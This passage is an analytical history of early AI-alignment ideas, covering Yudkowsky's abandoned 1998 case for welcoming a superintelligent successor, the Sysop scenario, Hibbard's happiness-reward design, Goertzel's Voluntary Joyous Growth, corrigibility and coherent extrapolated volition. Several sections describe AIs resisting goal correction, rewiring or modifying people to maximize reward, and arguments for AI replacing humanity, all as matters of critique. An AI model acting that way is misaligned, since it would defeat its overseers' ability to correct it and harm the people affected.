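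The last point is the weakest, because dying now instead of then would lose a billion years of human lives. Without it, the case depends on a forecast that the danger from nanotechnology was close, which other people could reasonably reject. It also depends on humanity being replaced by "something better". A parent might accept death for the sake of a child, but if the thing that replaces humanity pursues nothing of value, there is no such child, and the Shiva-Singularity is only an extinction. Yudkowsky thought the third step of his argument ruled this out, so he could calmly contemplate the death of everyone he loved. He wrote in 1998 that his dedication hardly changed as the relevant probabilities varied between 0% and 90%. He meant this as a sign of strength, but it also meant that very little evidence about what a superintelligence would do to people could have changed his plans.

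### The doubt of 2000

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky writes that he began to give up the view in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. This seemed a minor reason to him at the time.

Yudkowsky could reply from his premises that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, including respecting people's wishes. But he realized that these people would still have a motive to oppose his project and support one that protected them if life turned out to be meaningless. This contradicted his belief that nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over the singularity. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather not die, whatever the truth about morality. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to fund something he would regret. He also refused to hide the problem,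 partly because someone might invent a reliable lie detector within thirty years.

So he set out to design a fallback morality for an AI, in case superintelligences did not produce their own motives from pure logic. For the first time he had to think about how to put a morality into a machine without assuming that it would find what was right by itself. He still saw this as a repair to a basically sound theory. His view had only partly changed when he revised the *Principles* in April 2001. He wrote there that if there is no ultimate good, the Apotheosis is "definitely the meaning that I'd currently choose". But that case was supposed to cancel out. Once he had a preference about what should happen in it, he had as much reason to plan for it as Atkins did.

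### Why intelligence does not supply goals

The larger change came later, and Yudkowsky described it in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another of the 2008 essays. Around 2002 he thought of intelligence mainly by contrast with natural selection, which produces complicated designs without foresight. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced a certain outcome, and therefore whatever earlier events would lead to it. The effect had no thoughts and did not evolve. Comparing it with a human mind and with natural selection, he saw that all three push the future into a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

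He then pictured an AI as a mechanism that takes in information through its senses and sends out instructions. A model predicts what each action would lead to, a "utility function" scores every outcome, and the system takes the action with the best predicted score. Making the system more intelligent improves its predictions and its search for actions but doesn't change the scores, and the mechanism has no step in which it discovers what it ought to want. A designer could therefore put in any utility function and get a machine that steers the future toward the outcomes that function scores highly.

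He also realized from this that his old design would have turned everything within its reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. The interim goal would cause this, because a machine that doesn't know its final goal, but believes it has one, will collect whatever would help with almost any goal. In 1998 he had expected a superintelligence that found life meaningless to stop and do nothing. But unless it became certain that life was meaningless, it would conclude from the cancellation step, as Yudkowsky had, that it should act as if something is worth doing, and it would go on preparing forever. Because people would be in the way of these preparations, he now thought the design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species".

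Roko, a commenter on the essay, objected that not every mind works like this. He didn't think his own did, and he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become utility maximizers. He also warned against building a utility maximizer just because the mathematics is simple. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not expected utility maximizers but said the insight was still valid.

Roko's objections are reasonable, but they don't make the young Yudkowsky's argument sound. It depended on superintelligences in general arriving at what is right, and a single workable design with an arbitrary goal is enough to refute that. The example doesn't settle how likely people are to build such a machine. Some ways of making an AI might give it decent motives by luck, or because it learns from people. But anyone who relies on that is predicting the result of a particular method, and can no longer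 appeal to the nature of intelligence.

The 2008 essays are recollections, and Yudkowsky warned that he was not sure of the order of events or even the year. One commenter who had followed his work placed the change about a year earlier. Yudkowsky's earlier account is closer to the events and is consistent with the essays. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) said that at sixteen he had made a "huge philosophical blunder" about how morality worked, and had thought that he only needed to create a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. In the same paper he wrote, about a different matter, that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", which is a fair criticism of an argument that starts with no values.

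In 2004 he was still convinced that he had no special moral wisdom and that no programmer should dictate values to humanity. But he no longer believed that a superintelligence would supply that wisdom on its own, so he proposed that the AI work out what people themselves would want.

### How much has to be passed on

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky argued that giving an AI a rough version of human values would not be enough. He imagined those values as a sum of separate parts, U1 + U2 + U3 and so on, up to perhaps U245, and supposed that programmers managed to copy only the first ten. The AI would then act with total disregard for the other 235.

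An AI given ten good things to pursue would give up any other good for a small gain in the ten. Suppose happiness is one of the ten and liberty isn't, and the AI can choose between a world with 99 units of happiness in which people are free and a world with 100 in which they are not. It will choose the second, because liberty has no score. A more capable AI would have more chances to make such exchanges, and a superintelligence would make them everywhere.

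Yudkowsky gave this argument its best-known form in his January 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". His main example was boredom. A mind that shared nearly all human values but lacked the wish for new experiences might spend the rest of time repeating one perfect experience. He concluded that a future that didn't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing worthwhile. At nineteen he had believed nearly the opposite, that human goals were the fragile ones and that their loss would be welcome.

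Defenders of the older view can reply that he is judging the future by human standards, which they had hoped to get beyond. That is true, and he would not have denied it. But people who welcome "something better" are also using a standard, and if it isn't a human one, they need to explain how they know the new mind meets it.

### Later defenders of successors

Some readers still find the original argument convincing. In the LessWrong discussion *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, one participant called the old conclusion very logical, though an extreme threat to humanity. Another thought Yudkowsky "simply became irrational" and let his emotions guide him. Neither addressed the argument's failure to show that knowing what is right leads to doing it.

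Goertzel put forward a more careful alternative in a 2015 essay on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He drew on the idea of "open-ended intelligence", which Weaver and Viktoras Veitas had developed. On their account, an intelligent system forms and changes its goals as it develops, so a superintelligence that pursues one fixed and pointless target is a poor model of how real minds grow. This strengthens Roko's point that utility maximizers are not the only possible minds. But a mind that changes its goals could also change them for the worse, and openness gives no reason to expect changes that people, or anyone else, would have cause to welcome.

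Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued that AIs will inevitably succeed humans. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain power over time. He thought people could regard the AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Patel accepted the argument but replied that succession covers many possible futures, and that parents who don't plan their children's lives still try to give them good values. This is a strong reply because people may be able to influence what succeeds them even if succession is inevitable.

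Daniel Faggella, who organized a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, avoids this objection by asking for a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. Unlike Yudkowsky in 1998, he doesn't assume that any superintelligence would qualify, and he opposes a race to build one. He wants the successor to be conscious and able to keep expanding what life can do. These requirements concern what the future should contain, and someone who values kindness or human survival more than expansion could dispute them.

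## The case for saying what a good future contains

Anyone who asks that a successor be conscious or kind is already describing part of a good future. Several early transhumanists thought that people should do this openly and in more detail. They all argued that if what people do now helps decide which of several very different futures comes about, refusing to say which is better isn't neutral, because it leaves the choice to chance or to whoever builds the first powerful AI.

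This argument depends on a condition that Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, stated clearly. He took the word "Transcension" from a novel by Damien Broderick and used it for any fundamental change in life and mind that technology brings about, however slowly. The singularity is the fast kind. He saw three possibilities:

1. Many different states could follow the Transcension, and present choices affect which one does.
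2. Whatever people do now, mind and reality will settle into the same basic state, which he called an attractor.
3. Humans will enter a domain that many other minds already occupy, and the way they arrive will make no significant difference to it.

He had no idea, he wrote, how to assign probabilities to these.

The case for describing a good future works only if the first possibility is true. In the other two, as Goertzel pointed out, the only ethical question is whether the state after the Transcension is better than what would exist without it. Somebody still has to judge that, but a yes or no is enough because there are no alternatives to rank.

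Being unsure which possibility is true doesn't defeat the argument. A group deciding which kind of Transcension to seek can ignore the second and third possibilities, because by definition the kind makes no difference in those cases. Yudkowsky's 1998 argument was meant to set aside the possibility of a meaningless universe in the same way, but here the reasoning is sound. It doesn't apply to the question of whether to seek a Transcension at all. If the single attractor is terrible, a high probability of reaching it is a good reason not to seek one.

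People's choices might matter enormously to the future in ways that nobody can predict. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers of an AI might have a huge effect on the destiny of the species, and added that a bird chirping at their window might too. If all human influence were like the bird's, a description of a good future wouldn't help people decide what to do. The case for describing one therefore needs at least one choice with a roughly foreseeable effect. The most plausible candidate was the choice of goals for the first superintelligence, and most of the proposals of the early 2000s were about those goals.

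People disagree about what is good in present human life, so Goertzel thought it foolish to expect them to agree about a post-human world, but equally foolish to ignore the question. He recognized that the question is hard because values for such a world have to be abstract enough to apply to minds unlike ours, yet definite enough to rule something out.

### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky (2001) gave the period's most concrete picture of the future, though he insisted that he wasn't prescribing it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* defined a Sysop, short for "system operator", as a superintelligent AI that provides an "operating system" for all the matter in the Solar System. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do whatever the inhabitants asked, including making them superintelligent, unless the request broke the rules of citizenship. Nobody could use it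 to kill someone, take more than their share of resources, or upload a person against their will.

He described how this might come about. A friendly AI develops nanotechnology by the quickest route and turns itself into the Sysop. It then sweeps the Earth with microscopic robots and offers everyone alive a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on Earth, perhaps only long enough to think about it. Because uploads might copy themselves so quickly that humanity would be destitute within seconds, he suggested that anyone who creates a new citizen should have to give it enough computing power to live on. People who refused the new technology, known as "pedestrians", could have the Earth, because it is a tiny fraction of the Solar System's mass.

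His argument for a Sysop began with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most humans live as software in independent communities called polises. Yudkowsky thought Egan had not addressed why the polises were all at peace. If attack is stronger than defense, one aggressor is enough to start a war. If defense is stronger, a ruler can create and torture trillions of conscious beings inside a polis and nobody outside can stop it, which Yudkowsky called the "hell polis" problem. Even if defenses were perfect, he expected people to keep building superintelligences until one turned out to be an aggressor and seized everything the existing ones did not protect. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

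Suppose, for illustration, that each new superintelligence independently has a 1% chance of being an aggressor. The chance that there are no aggressors is then about 37% among the first hundred (0.99^100) and under 1% among the first five hundred. Creating a single Sysop carries the 1% risk only once. But if the Sysop turns out badly, no protected communities will be left, whereas an aggressor that arrived late among many superintelligences might leave quite a few of them.

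Members of the Extropians list had been arguing about this since at least March 2000. One member thought mutually assured destruction was a cleverer idea than a Sysop. Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't work for nanotechnology, and certainly not for superintelligences. When the same member asked what would happen if someone wanted to take the Sysop's place, Yudkowsky answered, "I don't trust you," because he couldn't see that person's source code and probably wouldn't trust it if he could.

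In March 2001 Yudkowsky was repeating his "Standing Challenge", which asked people to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop wouldn't let them do. Full control of one's own nanobots didn't count, because he wanted to know what the person would do with them. Jim Fehlinger replied that he could at least think of a reason to be nervous, since a Sysop would presumably have to out-think any group of its clients to prevent conspiracies. A message that Yudkowsky quoted in the same thread raised some concrete cases: whether a person, or two friends together, could split off a private universe and leave the Sysop behind for good, and whether all the clients could unanimously decide to get rid of it.

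The freedom to leave permanently seems to meet the challenge. A Sysop that let people go beyond its reach for good could not prevent them from building a hell polis there, so it would have to stop anyone who might build one from leaving. More's open society depended on the freedom to leave, which the Sysop can't fully grant. Giving up that freedom may be worth it to prevent the torture of trillions, but it would still be a loss of freedom, and Yudkowsky had said that "No decrement of freedom is involved." He could reply that nobody *should* be able to leave on those terms, but then the challenge already assumes his view of which freedoms matter.

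Yudkowsky's main defense was that he was forecasting. In *Creating Friendly AI* he classed the Sysop as a subgoal, which is desirable only if its predicted results are. If someone showed that neither of his two problems existed, or that a Sysop wouldn't solve them, he would have no reason to want one. In December 2001 he told the Extropians list that the scenario was a prediction, not a decision, and that the first friendly superintelligence would decide whether anybody needed it. He discussed it only so he could say there were no known unsolvable problems between humanity and the singularity.

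This defense applies to the institution but not to the values behind it. The hell polis is a problem only for someone who thinks that torture is bad wherever it happens and that the torturer's freedom doesn't excuse it. One of Yudkowsky's short summaries of friendly behavior at the time included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which partly describes a good future, though only by what it would lack. His list of "factual statements" that could count against a Sysop also included at least one moral claim, that imposing any single underlying moral rule is morally unacceptable, which no prediction about the consequences could settle.

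### Abolishing suffering

Under a Sysop, a person could go on suffering if they had chosen to. David Pearce wanted a future without any suffering and set out his program in his 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*. The manifesto is less concrete about institutions than the Sysop proposal but much more definite about what life should feel like.

One obvious difficulty is that pain is useful. Someone who felt none would leave a hand on a hot stove, so Pearce's degrees of bliss would have to serve the same purpose. Suppose experiences now range from −10, for agony, to +10, for ecstasy, and touching the stove takes a person from 2 to −8. If designers could compress the range to between +5 and +10, touching the stove might take the same person from 8 to 5.5. That would still be the worst thing to happen all day, and they would still pull the hand away. Their preferences would stay in the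 same order, and only the feelings attached to them would change. This assumes that people respond to the difference between two feelings and not to how bad the worse one is, a psychological claim that could be false.

If Pearce's program would leave the order of people's preferences intact, it is not as narrow as its single aim of abolishing suffering suggests. People would go on caring about friendship, music or justice and acting on these concerns. But this advantage comes from the method he chose. Giving a superintelligence only the instruction "abolish suffering" would be extremely dangerous, since killing everything that can suffer would satisfy it faster than any redesign.

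The program also can't rely on voluntary choice alone. Humans could decide for themselves whether to give up suffering, but Pearce included other animals, and someone would have to decide for them. That decision is easy for a person who thinks suffering is the most important evil, but not for one who thinks wild animals should be left to themselves. A better forecast wouldn't settle this disagreement because it is about values.

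### Machines that learn what makes people happy

Bill Hibbard, the critic of CEV, wanted to build a concern for happiness into the AI itself. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, began by rejecting laws of the kind that Isaac Asimov had written for his fictional robots, such as the rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Laws are ambiguous, and Hibbard worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought instead in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to repeat behavior that brings it a reward and to avoid behavior that brings a penalty. The designers would choose what counted as a reward:

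1. Simple machines learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness from people's faces, voices and body language.
2. The designers build the result into a far more intelligent machine as its innate values, so that human happiness rewards it and human unhappiness penalizes it.
3. The machine learns to predict future happiness, along with things like health and wealth, and treats the predictions as rewards too.

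Hibbard called the resulting motive love, and he wanted it to be unconditional and cover all humans. He thought giving the machine any interests of its own would be very dangerous.

Hibbard also warned that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. If eight people have a happiness of 9 and two have a happiness of 1, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 9 when the two die. He wanted the machine instead to love people as a mother loves her children, valuing each one and putting her effort where it is needed. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, made this a little more precise by proposing to combine everyone's happiness with a formula that counts unhappiness more heavily than happiness and gives a great deal of weight to the future. Counting unhappiness more heavily doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a dead person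 shows no unhappiness, so removing the miserable would raise the machine's score even more. The weight on the future could solve it, but only if the machine counts the happiness that the dead would otherwise have had.

Hibbard's good future included human equality as well as happiness. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he argued that ethics had gradually been moving toward equality, and that intelligent machines threatened to reverse this by ending the roughly equal distribution of intelligence. He called for a broad political movement to regulate the machines' motives so that the trend would continue. In 2001 he had expected voters to support such rules, as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

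In December 2002 a critic on SL4 complained that Hibbard's proposal was only a defense against the dangers of AI, when he should have been asking how far morality could improve beyond the human level. Hibbard answered that machines would learn from positive reinforcement as well as negative, and that his book described a sort of "heaven on earth".

Yudkowsky objected that the machine might never pursue what Hibbard intended. In 2004 he wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and in a 2006 draft he raised the same possibility about Hibbard's column. Hibbard replied indignantly in June 2006 that a superintelligence would not mistake a tiny picture for a person when ordinary humans can easily tell the difference. He also complained that Yudkowsky had criticized a version of the idea that Hibbard had since replaced, and had used the failure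 of some US Army neural networks against him, although Hibbard had never proposed using networks like those.

The first of these replies conflates two abilities. A superintelligence would certainly know that a picture isn't a person. But it would be trying to get rewards, and the part of it that hands out rewards might not make the same distinction. In the 2001 design, this part came from simpler machines, so it could be much easier to satisfy than the mind it was meant to guide. Hibbard expected it to recognize human expressions more accurately than people do. That may be true for expressions people actually have, but a superintelligence could produce things that resembled nothing in the training examples.

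The replacement Hibbard proposed in a July 2004 paper was better. The machine would keep learning who is human and what their happiness looks like, and would judge its progress by whether the humans it already recognized agreed. Separate processes would learn how to act, with the happiness of those humans as the reward. People who saw the machine producing smiley faces could object, and it would learn that pictures don't count. This works as long as people can object and the machine has no influence over what they say.

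Hibbard later decided that the idea was wrong for a similar reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that the AI would maximize its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He considered the argument about smiley faces moot and said that a new paper had replaced his proposals of 2001, 2004 and 2008. According to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's dated list of his work, the new paper won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute in December 2012, and he became a research associate there that month.

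The error he admitted is harder to repair than the one Yudkowsky accused him of. Better recognition wouldn't help, because the modified people really would be satisfied. Pearce also wanted to modify people so that they would be happy more easily, and that was the purpose of his whole program. Someone could accept Pearce's version and reject the other because people had agreed to Pearce's, or because it left their other concerns intact. These are good reasons, but they depend on valuing something besides happiness, so a person who valued only happiness would have no basis for preferring Pearce's future.

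### From happiness to Voluntary Joyous Growth

Goertzel's principle was the most abstract of the four proposals. He started with a goal he called Cosmic Hedonism, which is to maximize happiness in the universe, and revised it to fix its problems. He wasn't too worried that nobody could define happiness, since working out what it is could be part of the goal. He worried more about the "universal orgasm", a universe that consists of one enormous wave of joy and contains no minds, life or anything else we know.

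Goertzel therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of the patterns in the universe. Joyous Growth, as he called the combination, rules out unchanging ecstasy. However, it gives humans no protection. Goertzel wrote that we are so far from maximally happy that we are "basically begging to be transcended". An AI that followed the principle could painlessly kill unhappy or unproductive people and replace them with better minds.

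He added choice last, and the result was Voluntary Joyous Growth. Under this principle, sentient beings should be allowed to choose their own destiny, even if they choose to be unhappy or to stagnate. Killing people who want to live now counts against a plan, and the AI has a reason to help them grow instead.

In this scheme, happiness and growth can outweigh choice. When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel sided with the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth in the universe. He also considered a version that put choice first and used happiness and growth only to settle conflicts. He objected that all the minds in the universe might then choose to live in separate video games, where they would never come into conflict but might stay unhappy and unchanging for eternity.

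Goertzel said that it is usually impossible to maximize happiness, growth and choice all at once, so in practice one has to maximize a weighted average of them. He did not give the weights, but they can determine which future ranks higher, as a hypothetical example shows. In one future, the Garden, humans keep the Earth much as it is and live as they like. In the other, the Expansion, superintelligences fill the Solar System with new kinds of minds and overrule many of the people who object. The Garden might score 8 out of 10 for happiness, 2 for growth and 9 for choice, and the Expansion 7, 10 and 4.

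| Weights on happiness, growth and choice | Garden | Expansion | Preferred future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third each | 6.3 | 7.0 | Expansion |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 7.3 | 6.1 | Garden |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 5.2 | 7.9 | Expansion |

Two people using the weights in the last two rows would agree on all three of Goertzel's values and on how important happiness is, but would still work for opposite futures.

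The result also depends on the scale, which sets an artificial maximum of 10 for growth. Patterns in the universe could keep multiplying for billions of years, while the present human population has a limited number of choices that can be frustrated. If the Expansion's score for growth could rise above 16, it would win even with the weights in the second row. With no ceiling on growth, any weight on it, however small, could eventually outweigh everything that humans want. Goertzel said that an AI following his principle would respect people's choices and count them in the equation, but counting them protects them only weakly if growth can outweigh them.

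He didn't claim to have proved that these were the right values. He thought that reasoning about ethics has to stop at premises that people choose nonrationally. He suggested that some premises convince more people than others because they are "universal attractors", patterns that tend to appear in many complex systems. But his own objection to the Extropians in 1996, that what is easy to reach need not be good, applies to values too, since harmful patterns such as parasitism also appear in many complex systems.

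### What a short list leaves out

In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky mocked people who claimed to have found the "Four Great Moral Principles" that were all anyone needed to program into an AI. To criticize them, he imagined a sum of 245 human drives from which programmers copy only ten, and he thought even those ten would be copied inaccurately. But he said most of these people wanted only to give the AI a few moral statements that sounded good to humans, without trying to copy drives at all. A human student can understand "protect people from harm" without being told that locking everyone indoors would be wrong, because the student has roughly the same emotions as the teacher. An AI given only the statement would have nothing to interpret it with.

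He also complained that these lists came with no remedy if they were wrong. No one who proposed a list, he wrote, asked "what if I got the Four Great Moral Principles wrong?" The programmers might not be the wisest people alive, the wisest people alive might still get it wrong, and humankind might outgrow the whole philosophy in a few million years. Slavery had once seemed normal and harmless to many people. He suggested that later generations might be as horrified by keeping chimpanzees in cages, or by sending children to school, as people now are by slavery.

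The lack of a way to correct the AI is a more serious fault than the list's omissions. A longer list would omit less, but the items on it could be just as wrong. If people could reliably correct the AI, they could start with quite a poor list and add to it whenever they noticed something missing.

Hibbard had a partial answer to both complaints. In his design, happiness is a signal that depends on people's other drives. If they value liberty and lose it, they will be unhappy, and the machine will learn to leave them free even though no programmer mentioned liberty. The signal also never stops. In December 2005 Hibbard objected to theories that assume a "final" state for humanity, because history had always left room for further progress, and he wanted the machine and humanity to go on interacting. But both answers rely on people becoming unhappy when something goes wrong, and in 2012 he admitted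 his error, which was that the machine would have a motive to prevent that unhappiness. If it altered people so that they didn't mind losing their liberty, they would give no sign that anything was missing.

Goertzel had already answered several objections in his essay, published in February 2004, three months before Yudkowsky's paper. He said he had deliberately kept his list of values minimal and left out some things he thought important. He had strongly considered adding compassion but decided that it follows from the other values, because being good to others generally leads them to contribute to the joy and growth of the universe. He gave the example of a small tribe, whose members survive better if they keep one another alive and healthy. The example is a poor guide to a superintelligence, which might need nothing from humans. Goertzel claimed only that a moderate level of compassion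 would emerge.

Philip Sutton, one of the first people to read the list, noticed that Goertzel's earlier draft had left out the preservation of what already exists. Goertzel named this value Nostalgia and admitted that he had omitted it because it was "not all that important to me personally". He expected the universe to have room for both old and new, but if it ever filled up, he would favor growth. The omission illustrates Yudkowsky's point very well, because it came from Goertzel's own taste.

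Goertzel's best reply to Yudkowsky is that he valued choice. He was attached to his family, his pets and his Jimi Hendrix CDs, but he saw no need for a principle about them as long as he could choose to keep them. Valuing choice can cover all the other drives without anyone having to list them. This makes Yudkowsky's objection much weaker against Goertzel than against someone who tells an AI to maximize happiness alone.

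Choice helps people less if the list itself is wrong. Goertzel called his preference for Voluntary Joyous Growth tentative. The main alternative he saw was an "AI Big Brother" that would keep the peace and stop humans from creating dangerous technology. He wanted much more research, mostly on primitive AIs, to understand the risks of both. Such research would let people correct the principle before a superintelligence adopted it. Afterward, if nearly everyone came to think the AI valued growth too much, it would treat their objection as one more choice and weigh it against growth, using the very weights they objected to.

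## The case for fixing a procedure instead of an outcome

Yudkowsky had been working on this problem of correction since 2001. At first he asked only how to build an AI that would let people change its goals. By 2004 he had also proposed CEV, a way to decide what those changes should be.

### Goals that might be mistaken

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky explained why an AI with fixed goals would resist correction. Suppose the AI pursues three goals for their own sake, and a programmer wants to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self will work for all three goals if it refuses and for only two if it agrees, so it refuses.

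Goals that are only means to something else are easier to change. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both factions ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI directing traffic there could stop favoring the left as soon as it learned that the right was safer. He wanted an AI to treat its ultimate goals similarly, as hypotheses about what Friendliness means. The AI's current description of Friendliness could then be wrong, just as a map can be wrong about the territory. He called this "external reference semantics".

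An AI like this has its own reasons to accept correction. In Yudkowsky's example, a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, so the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. This doubt about the description usually doesn't affect which plan the AI chooses, because it lowers every plan's score equally. But it counts against any plan that would stop the AI from learning more, for instance by shutting the programmers out. An AI unsure between two meanings of Friendliness might have a 90% chance of choosing the right one if it asks the programmers, but only a 50% chance if it doesn't.

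The AI treats what its programmers tell it as evidence. Suppose it thinks an action is 90% likely to be Friendly. In 100,000 such cases, the action is Friendly in 90,000, and the programmers mistakenly object in 9 of them. It is unFriendly in the other 10,000, and they object in 9,000. An objection therefore raises the chance that the action is unFriendly from 10% to 99.9% (9,000 out of 9,009). If the programmers say nothing, the chance that the action is Friendly rises to about 95%, because they are more likely to speak up about a bad idea than a good one.

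Yudkowsky used four short comic dialogues to show what could still go wrong. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI refuses to be corrected because correction would mean fewer copies. The second thinks its real goal is the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, so it decides to rewire the programmer's brain. The third accepts the correction but has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation. Only the fourth asks before it acts. The second AI makes nearly the same mistake that Hibbard found in his own design eleven years later.

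It is hard to say what would make this design's hypotheses about Friendliness true or false, whereas a belief about the sky can be checked by looking at the sky. In 2001 the AI was to begin by assuming that the programmers knew what Friendliness was, but Yudkowsky also wanted an ideal AI to do the right thing even if all the programmers were wrong. If someone later wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the AI would redesign itself accordingly. Yudkowsky hoped that human moral reasoning, improved at every step, would lead competent teams to the same design, so that they would build "the Friendly AI" rather than one of many. The mathematics of correction could not show that moral reasoning works this way.

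In 2004 Yudkowsky admitted that he "flinched away" from the question of what an AI should value and "took refuge" in the structure of its goals. He thought this had turned out well, because the structure gave him a language for describing solutions. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), specified that the AI's hypotheses should be about what people would want under better conditions for deciding.

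### What Fred wants

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky called Fred's choice of box A his decision, and the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition". To find his volition, we imagine a Fred who knows where the diamond is and ask what he would choose. This imagined Fred is so similar to the real one that we hardly notice we have imagined him.

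The same method becomes much harder to apply if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and we ask him how to program a Friendly AI. He would need years of education and have to answer moral questions that he can't yet ask. Different possible futures would produce different Freds, who would write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognize himself in any of them. Still, some of his present wishes apply to what the AI should do. He wouldn't want it to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never seen a paperclip.

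CEV applies this question to all of humankind. Each of the eight clauses in its definition addresses something that could make people's decisions differ from their volition, or one person's volition differ from another's.

| Clause | What it allows for | Example or explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "knew more" | Mistakes about facts | Fred learns that the diamond is in box B |
| "thought faster" | Hasty or poor reasoning | After another week's thought, someone sees how to get a banana with three ropes and a teddy bear |
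| "were more the people we wished we were" | Desires people would rather not have | Fred wants to kill Steve but hopes to outgrow hatred |
| "had grown up farther together" | The influence of other people | Nobody should develop their views alone in a padded cell |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Decisions humankind has not made yet | The AI keeps the options open and waits |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Conflicts between people | A few people's firm wish can block many people's vague one |
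| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Disagreement about which desires should count | Fred may want to leave one of his desires out |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Faults in the procedure | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself |

The third clause takes the AI furthest from what people say they want. Fred claims that he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people. The AI examines his mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Even after learning that such beings are a myth, he would wish more strongly to be free of hatred and would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead. So his volition does not include the murder. The AI gets this result from Fred's own wish to be a better person, not from a rule favoring kindness. If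 Fred were proud of his hatred and wished he had more of it, the same clause could make his volition worse.

Goertzel had already raised a problem with this approach in his February 2004 essay. He discussed Yudkowsky's idea of "humaneness", which meant roughly the qualities that humans wish they had. He pointed out that most people consider belief in God a good part of human nature, so an AI built on humaneness would presumably believe in God too. Goertzel thought such belief was ethically undesirable. An AI could instead be built on what people would wish if they were wiser, but then someone has to define "wiser", and he thought this required a standard beyond anything humans are or wish they were.

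The definition that Yudkowsky published in May is a partial answer. He agreed that you can't ask how you would define wisdom if you were wiser, because you would need a definition of wisdom to start. But you can ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, and that improved self can then define wisdom for the next round. An AI using CEV wouldn't need its own view on religion, because people who knew more would keep their religious beliefs if they were true and give them up if they were false. The answer is only partial because two people could know everything relevant, think equally fast and still disagree about what wisdom is.

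### Counting a "no" for more than a "yes"

Yudkowsky used three measures of an extrapolation's reliability, and warned that better principles would probably replace them. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when a person wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree. At a medium distance, as with Fred's volition not to kill Steve, they would need a long education before it became obvious. At a long distance, they could not understand it.

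The AI would model people's minds in whatever detail the question required. Ideally it would estimate what someone would think if they had new knowledge, reflected for a year or grew up for another fifty years. Yudkowsky did not expect perfect predictions about individuals, but he thought large populations might be easier to predict. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humankind would agree to a proposal, without knowing how any particular person would vote.

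Coherent extrapolated volition would act where people's volitions agree strongly, weighing the strength and clarity of their wishes as well as the number of people who hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a minor and muddled preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gave no formula, but suppose we multiply each group's percentage by the strength of its wish on a scale of 1 to 10, and halve the result if the wish is muddled. A muddled wish of strength 2 held by 60% would score 60, while a clear wish of strength 9 held by 10% would score 90. Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a web page last updated in August 2023, applies this to animals. He thought that few people would strongly want to harm animals once a superintelligence could provide for people's needs, so a small group who strongly objected should be able to prevent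 it.

In 2004 Yudkowsky expected volitions to agree more than present opinions do, because many quarrels rest on different beliefs about facts, which knowing more would settle. He also thought that hatreds cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. This works well when the opposing groups are of similar size. When a large majority despises a small minority, little besides the minority's own objection counters the majority's wish, and that objection may be too weak to cancel it.

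Another of Yudkowsky's rules would help the minority. The AI needs far more agreement to steer people toward a particular future than to keep them out of one. He imagined an 80% probability that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The difference makes sense because wrongly forbidding one of a hundred possible futures eliminates only that future, while wrongly choosing one eliminates the other ninety-nine.

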